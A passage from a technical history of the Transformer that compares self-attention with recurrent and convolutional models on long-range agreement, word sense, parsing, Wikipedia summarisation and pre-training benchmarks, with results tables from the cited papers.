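| Convolutional | $O(\log_k n)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(knd^2)$ |
| Full self-attention | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(n^2d)$ |
| Restricted self-attention | $O(n/r)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(rnd)$ |

The logarithm in the convolutional row holds only for dilated convolutions. Ordinary ones, like those in ConvS2S, have paths of $O(n/k)$.

By these formulas, self-attention needs less computation than recurrence only when $n$ is smaller than $d$. With $d = 512$ and a sentence of 50 tokens, $n^2d$ is about 1.3 million and $nd^2$ about 13 million, so attention needs about a tenth of the computation. With 100,000 tokens, the figures are about 5.1 trillion and 26 billion, so attention needs about 195 times as much.

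The formulas leave out constant factors and the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the layer's output. For 50 tokens, those four matrices add about 52 million multiplications, while the eight matrices of an LSTM layer take about 105 million. On an ordinary sentence, attention therefore saves roughly half the computation rather than the nine tenths the formulas imply. For very long sequences, Vaswani and colleagues suggested the restricted form. With $r = 1{,}000$, attention over 100,000 tokens would take a hundredth of the computation, but a signal might need 100 steps to cross the text.

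Path length measures how many steps a signal takes but not how much of it is lost at each step, which weakens the argument. Fifteen steps are a serious obstacle for a simple recurrent network, but an LSTM can carry most of the gradient across them. A single attention step can also lose much of the signal. Suppose one token matters and all the others receive equal attention scores. For the important token to get half the weight, its score must exceed the others by $\ln 49 \approx 3.9$ in a text of 50 tokens and by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ in a text of 1,000. The path length is the same in both cases, but the model has to learn a much larger score gap for the longer text.

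Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention's short paths between distant words came "at the cost of reduced effective resolution", because attention averages over positions, and they offered multiple heads as the remedy. They also printed pictures of attention weights from the fifth of the six encoder layers. In one, several heads link "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads that they describe as "apparently involved" in working out what "its" refers to give the word sharply focused weights. They selected these examples and didn't report how often the heads behave this way.

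### Connection, learning, use and representation

The phrase "captures long-range dependencies" can refer to four different claims. A claim about connection means that a short path joins any two positions. A claim about learning means that training finds the distant links that matter and gives them enough weight for information to get through. A claim about use means that the trained model's output depends on the distant word, so that changing "keys" to "key" would change the verb from "are" to "is". A claim about representation means that the model's internal vectors record the correct relation, in this case that "keys" is the subject of the verb.

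Self-attention's design provides a direct connection between distant words, but how a model uses that connection depends on what it learned from its training data. A model may have a direct link from "are" to "keys" and never learn to use it. It may also use the link for the wrong reason, for example because "keys" and "are missing" often occurred together in its training text, and not because it identified "keys" as the subject. Plots of attention weights don't show which of these happened, since an attention head can put weight on a word that doesn't affect the output.

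Most early tests measured how often a model chose the right verb form as the distance between subject and verb grew. If accuracy holds up, the model must have learned to carry information across that distance and use it. Such tests provide little evidence about the model's representations unless their designers remove other clues to the answer.

### Contrastive translation pairs

BLEU can't show whether a system handles long-range dependencies better, because it counts matching sequences of one to four words. A verb in the wrong form lowers the score by the same amount whether its subject is next to it or twenty words away. In a 25-word translation, one wrong verb affects one of the 25 single words and at most four of the 22 four-word sequences, so a system could become much better at distant agreement with little change in its score.

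Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, introduced a more specific test for translation. A neural translator can assign a probability to any translation, even one it would not produce, so Sennrich paired human reference translations with copies containing a single error. For the English "that the plan will be approved", the correct German ends in the singular verb "wird" and the altered copy in the plural "werden". The model passes if it gives the correct version the higher probability. Sennrich used automatic rules to make about 97,000 of these contrastive pairs from WMT test sentences, of which 35,105 test subject-verb agreement. The estimated human ceiling on agreement is 99.8%, because a few references contain errors or leave the answer open.

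Sennrich's results show that translation models with similar BLEU scores can differ substantially in long-range subject-verb agreement. On the 2016 test set, a recurrent model that worked with pieces of words scored 26.7 BLEU, and one that worked with single characters scored 26.2. Their agreement accuracy was also close when the subject and verb were adjacent, at 95.2% and 94.5%, but it was 90.7% and 82.3% when more than 15 words separated them.

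Passing or failing a pair doesn't establish whether the model would choose the right verb in its own translation. In one case, the character-level model gave a higher probability to the version with the error, but its own translation used a different word order and had the correct verb. The pairs are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how many errors a reader would see.

### Agreement over distance in German

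*Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) tested the path-length argument directly, using Sennrich's pairs. The translation models were trained on about 5.9 million English–German sentence pairs. Three of them, an LSTM, a convolutional model and a Transformer, had eight layers each and used the same toolkit and training techniques. A stronger recurrent model came from another toolkit. It passes its state through two or more LSTM cells for every word, so its paths are at least twice as long as an ordinary LSTM's.

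After publication, they repeated the comparison using Domhan's configurations, which give the recurrent and convolutional models the Transformer's components other than self-attention. The table gives BLEU scores on the 2017 test set and agreement accuracy when the subject and verb are more than ten words apart.

| Model | BLEU | Agreement (%) | BLEU, matched | Agreement, matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
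| LSTM | 25.1 | 95.1 | 26.5 | 96.9 |
| Deeper recurrent model | 26.1 | 96.3 | – | – |
| Convolutional | 25.2 | 84.9 | 26.6 | 85.0 |
| Transformer | 27.5 | 97.1 | 27.4 | 96.6 |

In the original comparison, the Transformer had the highest average accuracy, but its advantage over the deeper recurrent model came from distances of 11 and 12 words. From 13 words onward, the recurrent model matched or beat it. Under the path-length argument, the Transformer's advantage should have grown with distance, because that is where short paths should help most.

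With matched components, the LSTM was 0.3 points more accurate than the Transformer. This lead is too small to count as a win, because the Transformer's own accuracy changed by 0.5 points between the two set-ups. But the result shows that a recurrent translator could handle agreement at these distances as well as a Transformer. The Transformer still had the better BLEU score, so its advantage must have come from something other than agreement at these distances.

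The convolutional results are even harder to reconcile with the argument. The convolutional model has shorter paths than the LSTM, yet it was ten points less accurate. This was partly because a position in its decoder could draw on only about 16 words of the translation. When Tang and colleagues widened the windows from three words to seven, this range grew to 48 words and accuracy rose to 91.3%, while BLEU fell from 25.2 to 24.6. But the model did worse than the LSTM even at distances within its range. To check whether their own version was at fault, Tang and colleagues also tested a 15-layer model that Gehring and colleagues had trained and released. It reached 92.7%, still below the LSTM.

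German agreement, however, doesn't test only how well a model remembers the German sentence. All these models have cross-attention, so when they choose the German verb they can look up the English subject, and sometimes an English verb that also shows the number. The recurrent models therefore have a short path to the subject's number too. This can't fully explain their results, because the convolutional model had the same access to the source and did much worse, but it could have narrowed the gap between recurrence and self-attention.

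### Word senses

Tang and colleagues suspected that the Transformer's real strength was working out what words mean in context. They tested this with a second set of contrastive pairs, built around ambiguous German nouns. "Schlange", for instance, can mean a snake or a line of people, and the altered translations use the wrong sense. The German–English set has 7,200 items covering 84 word senses, with an average of three or four wrong translations per item.

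Here the Transformer chose the right sense 90.3% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the LSTM and 82.3% for the convolutional model. It also beat the University of Edinburgh's 2017 competition system, which scored 87.9%. That system was a set of recurrent models with extra training data, and it was 1.4 BLEU points better than the Transformer at translating news. From German to French, the Transformer scored 76.7% and the LSTM 72.2%.

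Most of this lead disappeared once the models had matching components. The German–English scores became 89.1% for the Transformer, 88.1% for the LSTM and 87.2% for the convolutional model, and the French scores became 76.8%, 75.9% and 74.7%. Tang and colleagues concluded that Transformers are better at extracting meaning, but acknowledged that some of the advantage came from components other than self-attention. The Transformer came first in every comparison, but a lead of about one point is modest support for an explanation of its success, and there were no repeated training runs to show the normal variation. Tang and colleagues also didn't sort the items by distance, so the results don't show whether the helpful context was near or far.

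### English agreement without a source sentence

A language model has no source sentence, so it has to find the subject in the text it has already read. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg, had introduced a test of this kind using sentences from Wikipedia. The model reads a sentence up to the verb. After "the keys to the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. An LSTM they trained specifically to predict the verb's number was wrong 17% of the time when there were four attractors.

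Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, ran this test on an LSTM and a Transformer, both trained on a tenth of the same dataset. The LSTM was more accurate, and its lead grew with distance and with the number of attractors, whether the models were trained to predict the next word or only the verb's number. As general language models, the two had similar perplexities, 67.1 and 69.1.

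Tran and colleagues also looked at where the Transformer's attention went when it predicted the verb's number correctly. Some heads in the upper layers often gave their largest weight to the subject, but they did so less often the further away it was, even though self-attention could reach it directly at any distance. Tran and colleagues suggested that the LSTM does better because it has to compress everything it has read into one vector, which forces it to learn the structure of the sentence.

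They found a similar pattern in an artificial language of logical formulas, where the models had to decide how two formulas relate, for example whether one implies the other. The LSTM and the Transformer did about equally well when trained on formulas of every length, but the LSTM did better on longer formulas when the training formulas had at most six logical operators.

Tang and colleagues challenged the result on agreement because Tran and colleagues had tried only two or four attention heads, and with so few, nearby words might drown out distant ones. They trained small translation models on 135,000 sentence pairs with settings close to Tran's. On agreement beyond ten words, the LSTM scored 77.7%, while the Transformer scored 71.9% with two heads, 73.8% with four and 75.3% with eight. Going from two heads to eight closed 3.4 points of the 5.8-point gap, but hardly changed BLEU.

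The number of heads thus explains much of the Transformer's deficit but not all of it. Tang and colleagues pointed out that the task also differed from Tran's. The amount of training data probably matters too, because the deficit had vanished with 5.9 million sentence pairs. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) also notes that LSTMs tend to beat Transformers on such tasks when data are scarce. Model size matters as well, since in that paper's four training runs on English agreement, a smaller Transformer was more accurate than a larger one.

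Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, ran the English test too, and their figures don't show the LSTM's lead growing. They compared their models with the best LSTM from an earlier paper:

| Attractors | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) | Universal Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 96.9 |
| 3 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 94.0 |
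| 4 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| All sentences | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.2 |

The ordinary Transformer scored lower than the LSTM overall because it made more mistakes on the easy sentences, which are the great majority, but it was four points ahead on the hardest ones. The Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers, did better than the ordinary Transformer at every level of difficulty. Both connect any two words in a single step, so path length can't explain that difference.

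Dehghani and colleagues' results on LAMBADA show even more plainly that the Transformer could have direct access to earlier sentences without learning to use them. The test asks for the last word of a passage, which people can usually supply after reading the four or five sentences before it, but not from the final sentence alone. When trained as ordinary language models, the Transformer and the LSTM both got none of the test words right. Their perplexities on these words were 7,321 and 5,174, compared with 142 and 138 on similar passages not selected for difficulty.

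In an easier version of the task, the model picks the answer out of the earlier sentences, which contain it 81% of the time. The Transformer scored 39.9% and the LSTM 20.1%. Direct links seemed to help once the training task required the model to use earlier text.

Results were similarly mixed when the models copied strings of symbols. On strings of up to 55 symbols, the Transformer reproduced 63% perfectly and the LSTM 11%, as expected from the path-length argument. When the models trained on strings of 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 400, the Transformer scored 3% and the LSTM 9%. The Transformer's paths were just as short on the longer strings, but it had never learned to handle positions that far along.

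### Recurrent translators with the Transformer's other parts

Domhan's experiments suggest that self-attention was not decisive for translation. Recurrent models that borrowed everything else from the Transformer closed most of the gap with it in English-to-German translation. From Latvian to English, the upgraded recurrent model scored 17.8 BLEU points, against the Transformer's 18.5. On a small collection of about 200,000 sentences from TED talks, a model with a recurrent encoder and a self-attention decoder scored 25.8, slightly more than the full Transformer's 25.4.

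Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, built a recurrent translator that beat the Transformer. The group worked at Google and included Llion Jones and Niki Parmar from the original Transformer team. Their model, RNMT+, has six LSTM layers in the encoder, each reading in both directions, and eight in the decoder. It takes multi-head attention to the source, layer normalisation and label smoothing from the Transformer. RNMT+ scored 41.00 BLEU on English to French, compared with 40.73 for their big Transformer, and 28.49 on English to German, compared with 27.94. Both models had about 380 million weights.

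Removing the borrowed techniques one at a time hurt both models. On English-to-French translation, RNMT+ lost 0.56 points without multi-head attention and 0.67 without label smoothing, while the Transformer lost 0.90 and 0.24. All of these losses except the Transformer's 0.24 were at least as large as the difference between the two architectures. Training broke down for both models without layer normalisation.

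RNMT+, which used recurrence, could match the self-attention of the Transformer in quality, but it took about twice the GPU time. Both models trained for about 120 hours on English to French, RNMT+ on 32 GPUs and the Transformer on 16. Per GPU, the Transformer processed 50 training examples a second and RNMT+ processed 30.

Chen and colleagues also paired each type of encoder with the other type of decoder. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12, while a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.92. This agrees with Domhan's finding that self-attention is more useful in the encoder than in the decoder. Stacking Transformer layers on top of a trained recurrent encoder scored higher still, at 41.67, so the two kinds of layer seem to contribute partly different things.

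Tang and colleagues found that mixing the two architectures brought no such benefit on word senses. Their model with a Transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder scored 86.1% from German to English, between the LSTM and the Transformer. With matched components, it scored 87.8%, slightly below both.

### Agreement tests of pre-trained models

By early 2019, researchers could run the English agreement tests on much larger Transformers. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019), who had co-written the original agreement test, tested BERT, a Transformer encoder that Google had pre-trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. He hid the verb and compared the scores BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. The results surprised him because he had expected attention-based models to do worse than LSTMs. The smaller version of BERT was right 97% of the time with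 either one attractor or four.

A model might pass a subject-verb agreement test by knowing which nouns and verbs tend to go together. To rule this out, Goldberg used sentences from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, who had replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. BERT scored 83% on these, compared with 74% for Gulordava's LSTM. Goldberg also used artificial sentences with a clause between subject and verb, such as "the game that the guard hates is bad". BERT scored 89% on these, people 85%, and an LSTM in an earlier study 50%, no better than guessing.

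Goldberg warned that the scores were not strictly comparable. BERT was trained on more text than the LSTMs, and on different text. Its input also included the words after the verb, which can show whether the verb should be singular or plural. For this reason, Goldberg left out sentences with "is" and "are" from the natural and random-word sets, and also dropped sentences whose verbs were not single tokens in BERT's vocabulary.

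Thomas Wolf, of the software company Hugging Face, tried to separate some of these factors. Wolf (2019), in *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*, tested OpenAI's GPT, a Transformer of about the same size as the smaller BERT that has a causal mask and learned to predict the next token, as LSTM language models do. Wolf also tested BERT with everything after the verb cut off. On the Wikipedia sentences, the scores were:

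| Attractors | BERT, whole sentence (%) | BERT, text before the verb (%) | GPT, text before the verb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 97 | 82 | 77 |
| 3 | 96 | 82 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 82 | 70 |

GPT also used self-attention, but its accuracy fell as the number of attractors grew. It scored 73% on the random-word sentences, about the same as Gulordava's LSTM, but beat the LSTM by 73% to 50% on sentences with a clause between subject and verb. Wolf suggested that BERT's strong results may come more from its training task, or from processing text in both directions, than from self-attention.

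BERT's score fell by about 15 points when the rest of the sentence was cut off, which fits that suggestion, although some of the drop may have come from BERT having rarely seen such fragments in training. Training text is another possible cause, since GPT was trained only on books, BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and the test sentences came from Wikipedia. The much smaller Transformer that Dehghani and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia agreement data scored 90% with four attractors, 20 points more than GPT, but on a version of the test that still included sentences with "is" and "are". These experiments show that a pre-trained Transformer can get distant agreement right, but they can't show that self-attention is the reason, because none of them trained an LSTM and a Transformer of BERT's size on the same text and task with the same scoring.

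Later work confirmed BERT's high scores and found limits to them. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested BERT on several kinds of grammatical agreement in 26 languages and found it right in 94.3% of cases. It did slightly worse on the kinds that usually span longer distances, such as agreement between subject and verb. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) returned to meaningless sentences, this time controlling their grammatical structure, and found that attractors did cause errors in them. BERT's success on ordinary sentences therefore depended partly on familiar combinations of words, which makes it weaker evidence that the model represents the grammatical relation itself. Goldberg's random-word set could hardly have revealed the effect of attractors, since only 72 of its 383 sentence pairs contained one.

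Agreement can also be hard when the verb is close to its subject. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". Only three words separate the verb "holds" from its subject, "man". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that adding a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" sharply reduced accuracy in such tests. Lampinen objected in 2024 that people receive instructions before taking the tests, and a large language model has since outperformed people on almost all of these constructions.

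## From translation to parsing and article writing, 2017–2018

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on one task besides translation, constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. The experiment was small, but it gave the first sign that the design could work on other tasks. In 2018, other teams at Google trained Transformers to write Wikipedia articles and to predict text one character at a time. These models kept the design but learned their weights from scratch. Meanwhile, researchers outside Google were trying to reuse the weights of translation models.

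### Parsing as translation

To parse "The cat chased the mouse", a model has to find four phrases: the sentence itself (S), the noun phrases "The cat" and "the mouse" (NP), and the verb phrase "chased the mouse" (VP). Some of these lie inside others, so together they form a tree, but a translation model can only output a sequence. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, got around this by going through the tree from the top, left to right. They wrote an opening bracket at the start of each phrase, a closing bracket at its end, and "XX" for each word:

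`(S (NP XX XX )NP (VP XX (NP XX XX )NP )VP )S`

A translation model can learn to produce such strings without any built-in knowledge of trees. But parsing differs from translation in that the output is much longer than the input (here, 13 symbols for five words), and every opening bracket must be closed, so the last symbol here depends on the first. Vinyals and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. It left brackets unbalanced in 25 of 1,700 development sentences, and they repaired these outputs by adding brackets at one end.

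Parsers are usually measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser found. A parser that found three of the four phrases above and added a wrong one would score 75. The LSTM scored below 70 on the test set without attention and 88.3 with it.

Vaswani and colleagues used a Transformer with four layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They adjusted the dropout, learning rate and beam size, and kept the other settings from translation. They trained one version on the same 40,000 sentences and another with about 17 million extra sentences, nearly all of which older parsers had labelled.

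| Parser | Training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 40,000 sentences | 88.3 |
| BerkeleyParser | 40,000 sentences | 90.4 |
| Transformer | 40,000 sentences | 91.3 |
| Recurrent neural network grammar, discriminative | 40,000 sentences | 91.7 |
| Recurrent neural network grammar, generative | 40,000 sentences | 93.3 |
| Transformer | 17 million extra sentences | 92.7 |
| Recurrent multi-task model | Parsing and other tasks | 93.0 |

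Trained on 40,000 sentences, the Transformer beat both the LSTM and the BerkeleyParser, a standard parsing program. Its three-point lead over the LSTM is not all due to self-attention, because the LSTM had only 256 units per layer. The lead was much smaller with extra data. Vinyals and colleagues reported a score of 92.5 for an LSTM trained on about 11 million sentences, although Vaswani and colleagues listed that result as 92.1.

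Vaswani and colleagues wrote that only the recurrent neural network grammar had done better. But their own results table also includes a score of 93.0 from *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2015), which used a recurrent model that shared an encoder between tasks such as parsing and translation.

Chris Dyer and colleagues introduced a parser with tree structure built into it in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016). Each time the network completes a phrase, it combines the parts into a single vector. The discriminative version predicts a tree for a given sentence, while the generative version models the sentence and the tree together. *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (2016) reports a score of 93.3 for the generative version without any additional data, which is higher than the score of a Transformer trained on over 400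 times as many sentences. It also lists 92.6 for an ordinary LSTM language model that was trained on bracketed trees and picked the best of several candidate parses. The Transformer was therefore not the best parser available for a small dataset, but it was impressive that a translation model came so close with so little adjustment.

Self-attention did even better in a parser designed for the task. In *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, Kitaev and Klein (2018) replaced the parser's LSTM encoder with a self-attentive one. The new parser scored 93.55 without outside data, a record for a single model, and 95.13 with pre-trained word representations.

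Parsers that treat parsing as translation have since come to nearly match dedicated parsers. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026) fine-tuned BART, a Transformer pre-trained to restore damaged text, without changing its architecture. It scored 96.24, compared with 96.40 for the best dedicated parser. Their output format keeps the words of the sentence and inserts the tree symbols between them, which suits a decoder that has already learned to write text.

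### Writing Wikipedia articles

In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) applied the Transformer to much longer inputs. The model had to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the article's cited sources and web search results. The team, which included Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer from the original Transformer project, collected about 1.9 million training examples. The median opening section had 78 words, while the median set of search results had about 49,000.

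No model could then process that much text, so Liu and colleagues ranked the source paragraphs by how well they matched the article's title. They gave the model the title followed by the top-ranked paragraphs, up to a limit of $L$ tokens. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the generated text and the real article, allowing gaps.

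They began with the standard encoder-decoder Transformer, which worked best with 500 to 1,000 input tokens and failed to learn at 2,000. They then removed the encoder and turned the task into language modelling. The conversion is easiest to follow with a short translation. Take the French input "le chat dort" and the English output "the cat sleeps". An encoder-decoder processes the French in one network and predicts the English in another. Liu and colleagues' method joins the two with a separator token, written here as a bar:

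le chat dort | the cat sleeps

A decoder with a causal mask now learns to predict every token from the ones before it. When it predicts "chat" from "le", it is learning ordinary French. When it predicts "cat" from "le chat dort | the", it is learning to translate. For an input $m$, a separator $\delta$ and an output $y$, training maximises

$$\log p(m,\delta,y) = \sum_i \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i}) + \log p(\delta \mid m) + \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid m,\delta,y_{<j})$$

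where $m_{<i}$ means the input tokens before $m_i$. The last sum is what an encoder-decoder maximises, and the first is plain language modelling on the input. To translate a new sentence, a user gives the model "le chat dort |" and lets it continue. For the model, this is the same operation as continuing any other text.

The conversion removes cross-attention, because "cat" can now attend to "chat" through self-attention, and it also removes almost half the weights. But the causal mask now applies to the input, so "chat" can no longer attend to "dort", as it could in an encoder. Liu and colleagues believed that the new layout was easier to train because the input tokens also provide an error signal. They also suspected that, when input and output are in the same language, an encoder and a decoder each have to learn it. They didn't test either explanation on its own.

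The decoder-only model kept improving as inputs grew to 4,000 tokens, at which point the GPUs ran out of memory. Liu and colleagues then made it possible to train on inputs of 11,000 tokens by alternating two kinds of attention that compute fewer scores, over five layers. Local attention divides the text into blocks of 256 tokens and lets tokens attend only within their own block. Compressed attention covers the whole text but first merges every three neighbouring keys into one, and does the same with the values. For 11,000 tokens, full attention computes 121 million scores per head, compared with 2.8 million for local attention and about 40 million for compressed attention.

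| Model | Input tokens | Log perplexity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Encoder-decoder Transformer | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Decoder-only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder-only, cheaper attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
| Same, with 128 experts | 11,000 | 1.93 | 37.9 |
| Same, with 256 experts | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The LSTM's poor score is weak evidence against recurrence, because the network had only two layers of 128 units, while the encoder-decoder Transformer had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with vectors of 512 numbers.

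The results also don't establish that decoder-only models write better articles. The plain decoder-only model had a better perplexity than the encoder-decoder but a slightly lower ROUGE-L score, even with eight times as much input. The higher scores came after Liu and colleagues added more efficient attention, longer inputs and, in the last two rows of the table, experts, which are extra feed-forward networks of which each token uses only a few. They didn't try the more efficient attention in an encoder-decoder. The best model had the most experts but not the longest input, so added capacity seems to have helped more than the last 3,500 tokens of input. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges preferred this model to the encoder-decoder by 1.5 to 1.

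The choice of paragraphs affected the score far more than the layout did. With 500 input tokens, the encoder-decoder scored 4.0 with unranked paragraphs, 34.2 with paragraphs ranked by title, and 59.3 when a "cheating" method picked the paragraphs that shared the most word pairs with the real article. Longer inputs may therefore have helped mainly by including useful paragraphs that the ranking had placed too low. That would require the model to find relevant text in a long input, but not necessarily to connect distant parts of it.

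Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write whole articles from only a title. Given "Wings Over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, it produced one article about a studio album and another about a 2010 film. Both had the form of Wikipedia entries, but the facts were invented.

### A Transformer trained only as a language model

Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, dropped the separate input and output. Their 64-layer Transformer used a causal mask and predicted the next character of Wikipedia text from the previous 512. Llion Jones, from the original Transformer team, co-wrote the paper.

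Character models usually report bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the correct characters, where lower is better. On text8, a set of 100 million characters, the scores were:

| Model | Weights in training (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Best LSTM variant | 45 | 1.27 |
| Same, updating its weights during the test | 45 | 1.19 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 44 | 1.18 |
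| Transformer, 64 layers | 235 | 1.13 |

The 12-layer model gives the fairest comparison because it was about the same size as the LSTM variant. Part of its advantage may have come from extra training tasks, such as predicting the character after next and making predictions from the middle layers as well as the last. Al-Rfou and colleagues had trouble training more than ten layers without such tasks, and removing the middle-layer predictions worsened the 64-layer model's score on development data from 1.06 to 1.16.

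They suggested that the Transformer did well because it can pass information quickly over any distance. Their figures give only limited support for this. When they restricted the 64-layer model to the last 64 characters, about a dozen words, it scored 1.26, slightly better than the LSTM variant's 1.27. The Transformer was five times as large as the LSTM, and its advantage here can't have come from using distant text. More context improved the score by smaller and smaller amounts, to 1.20 with 128 characters, 1.16 with 256 and 1.13 with 512. They saw no further gain at 1,024.

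The model could, however, use a distant word. Al-Rfou and colleagues replaced "elizabeth" in a passage with the invented name "zjakdmu bmijwxn" and repeated the name 434 characters later. The model gave the first "z" of the repeated name a low probability, but then ranked each remaining letter of "zjakdmu" first. It did the same for the rest of the surname after the "b". It could not predict the invented name when given the original passage as context, so it must have copied the name from the earlier text. This is direct evidence that the model used distant text, but it comes from a single made-up example.

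The model carried no state forward, so it had to process all 512 characters again for each new character. On a large news dataset, its score converted to a perplexity of 40.6 per word, worse than the 23.7 reached by a word-level system from 2016.

### Reusing the weights of translation models

In *Learned in Translation* (2017), McCann, Bradbury and colleagues tried to transfer what a translation model had learned. They noted that computer vision researchers routinely started from networks already trained to classify images, and hoped translation could serve the same purpose for language. They argued that translating requires preserving the content of the source sentence, and that translation data are plentiful compared with labelled data for most other language tasks.

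Their translator was an LSTM with attention, not a Transformer. After training it to translate English into German, they kept only the encoder and froze its weights. For each word in a new task, they joined the encoder's output to the word's GloVe vector, a pre-trained vector that is the same in every sentence. They called the encoder's outputs context vectors, or CoVe, because each one depends on the surrounding words. For example, "bank" would get different context vectors beside "river" and beside "loan".

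On validation data, CoVe improved results on all seven datasets. F1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rose from 76.0 to 79.5, and accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews rose from 88.4% to 91.1%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gain was only 0.2 points. CoVe helped less when its encoder was trained on less translation data. The 79.5 on SQuAD came from an encoder trained on 7 million sentence pairs. An encoder trained on 30,000 translated image captions scored 76.5 and did slightly worse than GloVe alone on three of the other datasets.

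So a translation encoder learned something reusable. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, asked whether translation was the best task to learn it from. They trained LSTMs on several tasks using the same English text, froze them, and trained small classifiers to predict grammatical labels from their hidden states. The labels were parts of speech and supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours, for instance that "chased" takes a noun phrase on either side. The table gives accuracy for the best layer of each network after training on 5 million sentences.

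| Training task | Part of speech (%) | Supertag (%) | Supertag, 1% of the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation, with attention | 96.0 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Language modelling, forwards only | 94.7 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| None (random weights) | 93.8 | 85.4 | 62.0 |

Language modelling did slightly better than translation, but only when the model combined forward and backward networks. The forward-only model did much worse than translation on supertags, and when labels were plentiful it did worse even than an untrained network. The untrained network read in both directions, so its states contained traces of later words, which the forward-only model never received. Zhang and Bowman found that a classifier with enough examples could memorise which words occur together and which labels they take. With only 1% of the labels it could not,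 and the untrained network performed worst.

Zhang and Bowman also pointed out that their test may favour language models, which, like the classifiers, learn from a prediction at every word. But after training on only 1 million sentences, the two-way language model scored 92.5% on supertags, more than the translation encoder did with 5 million. It also needed no translations, so it could be trained on far more text, although in this experiment going from 5 million sentences to 63 million added only half a point.

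Later Transformers kept the design but were not trained to translate. One was GPT, a decoder-only model that OpenAI pre-trained on books and released in June 2018. De Oliveira and Láinez Rodrigo (2019) combined such pre-training with Liu and colleagues' format in *Repurposing Decoder-Transformer Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*. They joined each news article to its summary in a single sequence and fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT's successor, on these sequences. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with a reference summary, while a model trained from scratch scored 36.1.

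## Pre-training and fine-tuning with GPT and BERT, 2018–2019

Training a model to predict words proved a better way to get reusable weights than training it to translate. In pre-training, a model learns from a lot of plain text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming tokens. In fine-tuning, it continues training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both Transformers, made this two-stage method standard in 2018. But the method began with LSTMs, so its success isn't by itself evidence for self-attention.

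### Recurrent forerunners

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pre-trained one LSTM to predict the next word and another, an autoencoder, to read a whole text into a single vector and reproduce the text from it. They then initialized an LSTM document classifier with the learned weights and fine-tuned all of them.

The main test was IMDb, a set of film reviews averaging 241 words, which the model had to label as positive or negative. An LSTM with random starting weights got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. Starting from pre-trained word vectors alone reduced this to 10.0%, and starting from the autoencoder's weights reduced it to 7.2%, slightly better than the previous record of 7.4%. The error rate with the language model's weights is 7.6% in the results table but 9.0% in the paper's text.

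Pre-training also made the LSTM easier to train. Without it, training broke down when Dai and Le enlarged the network or sent the error signal further back through the text. They suspected that the autoencoder did better than the language model because language modelling trains the network's state to hold only what it needs to predict the next few words. Their evidence was mixed, since the language model did slightly better at sorting newsgroup emails, which were longer on average than the film reviews.

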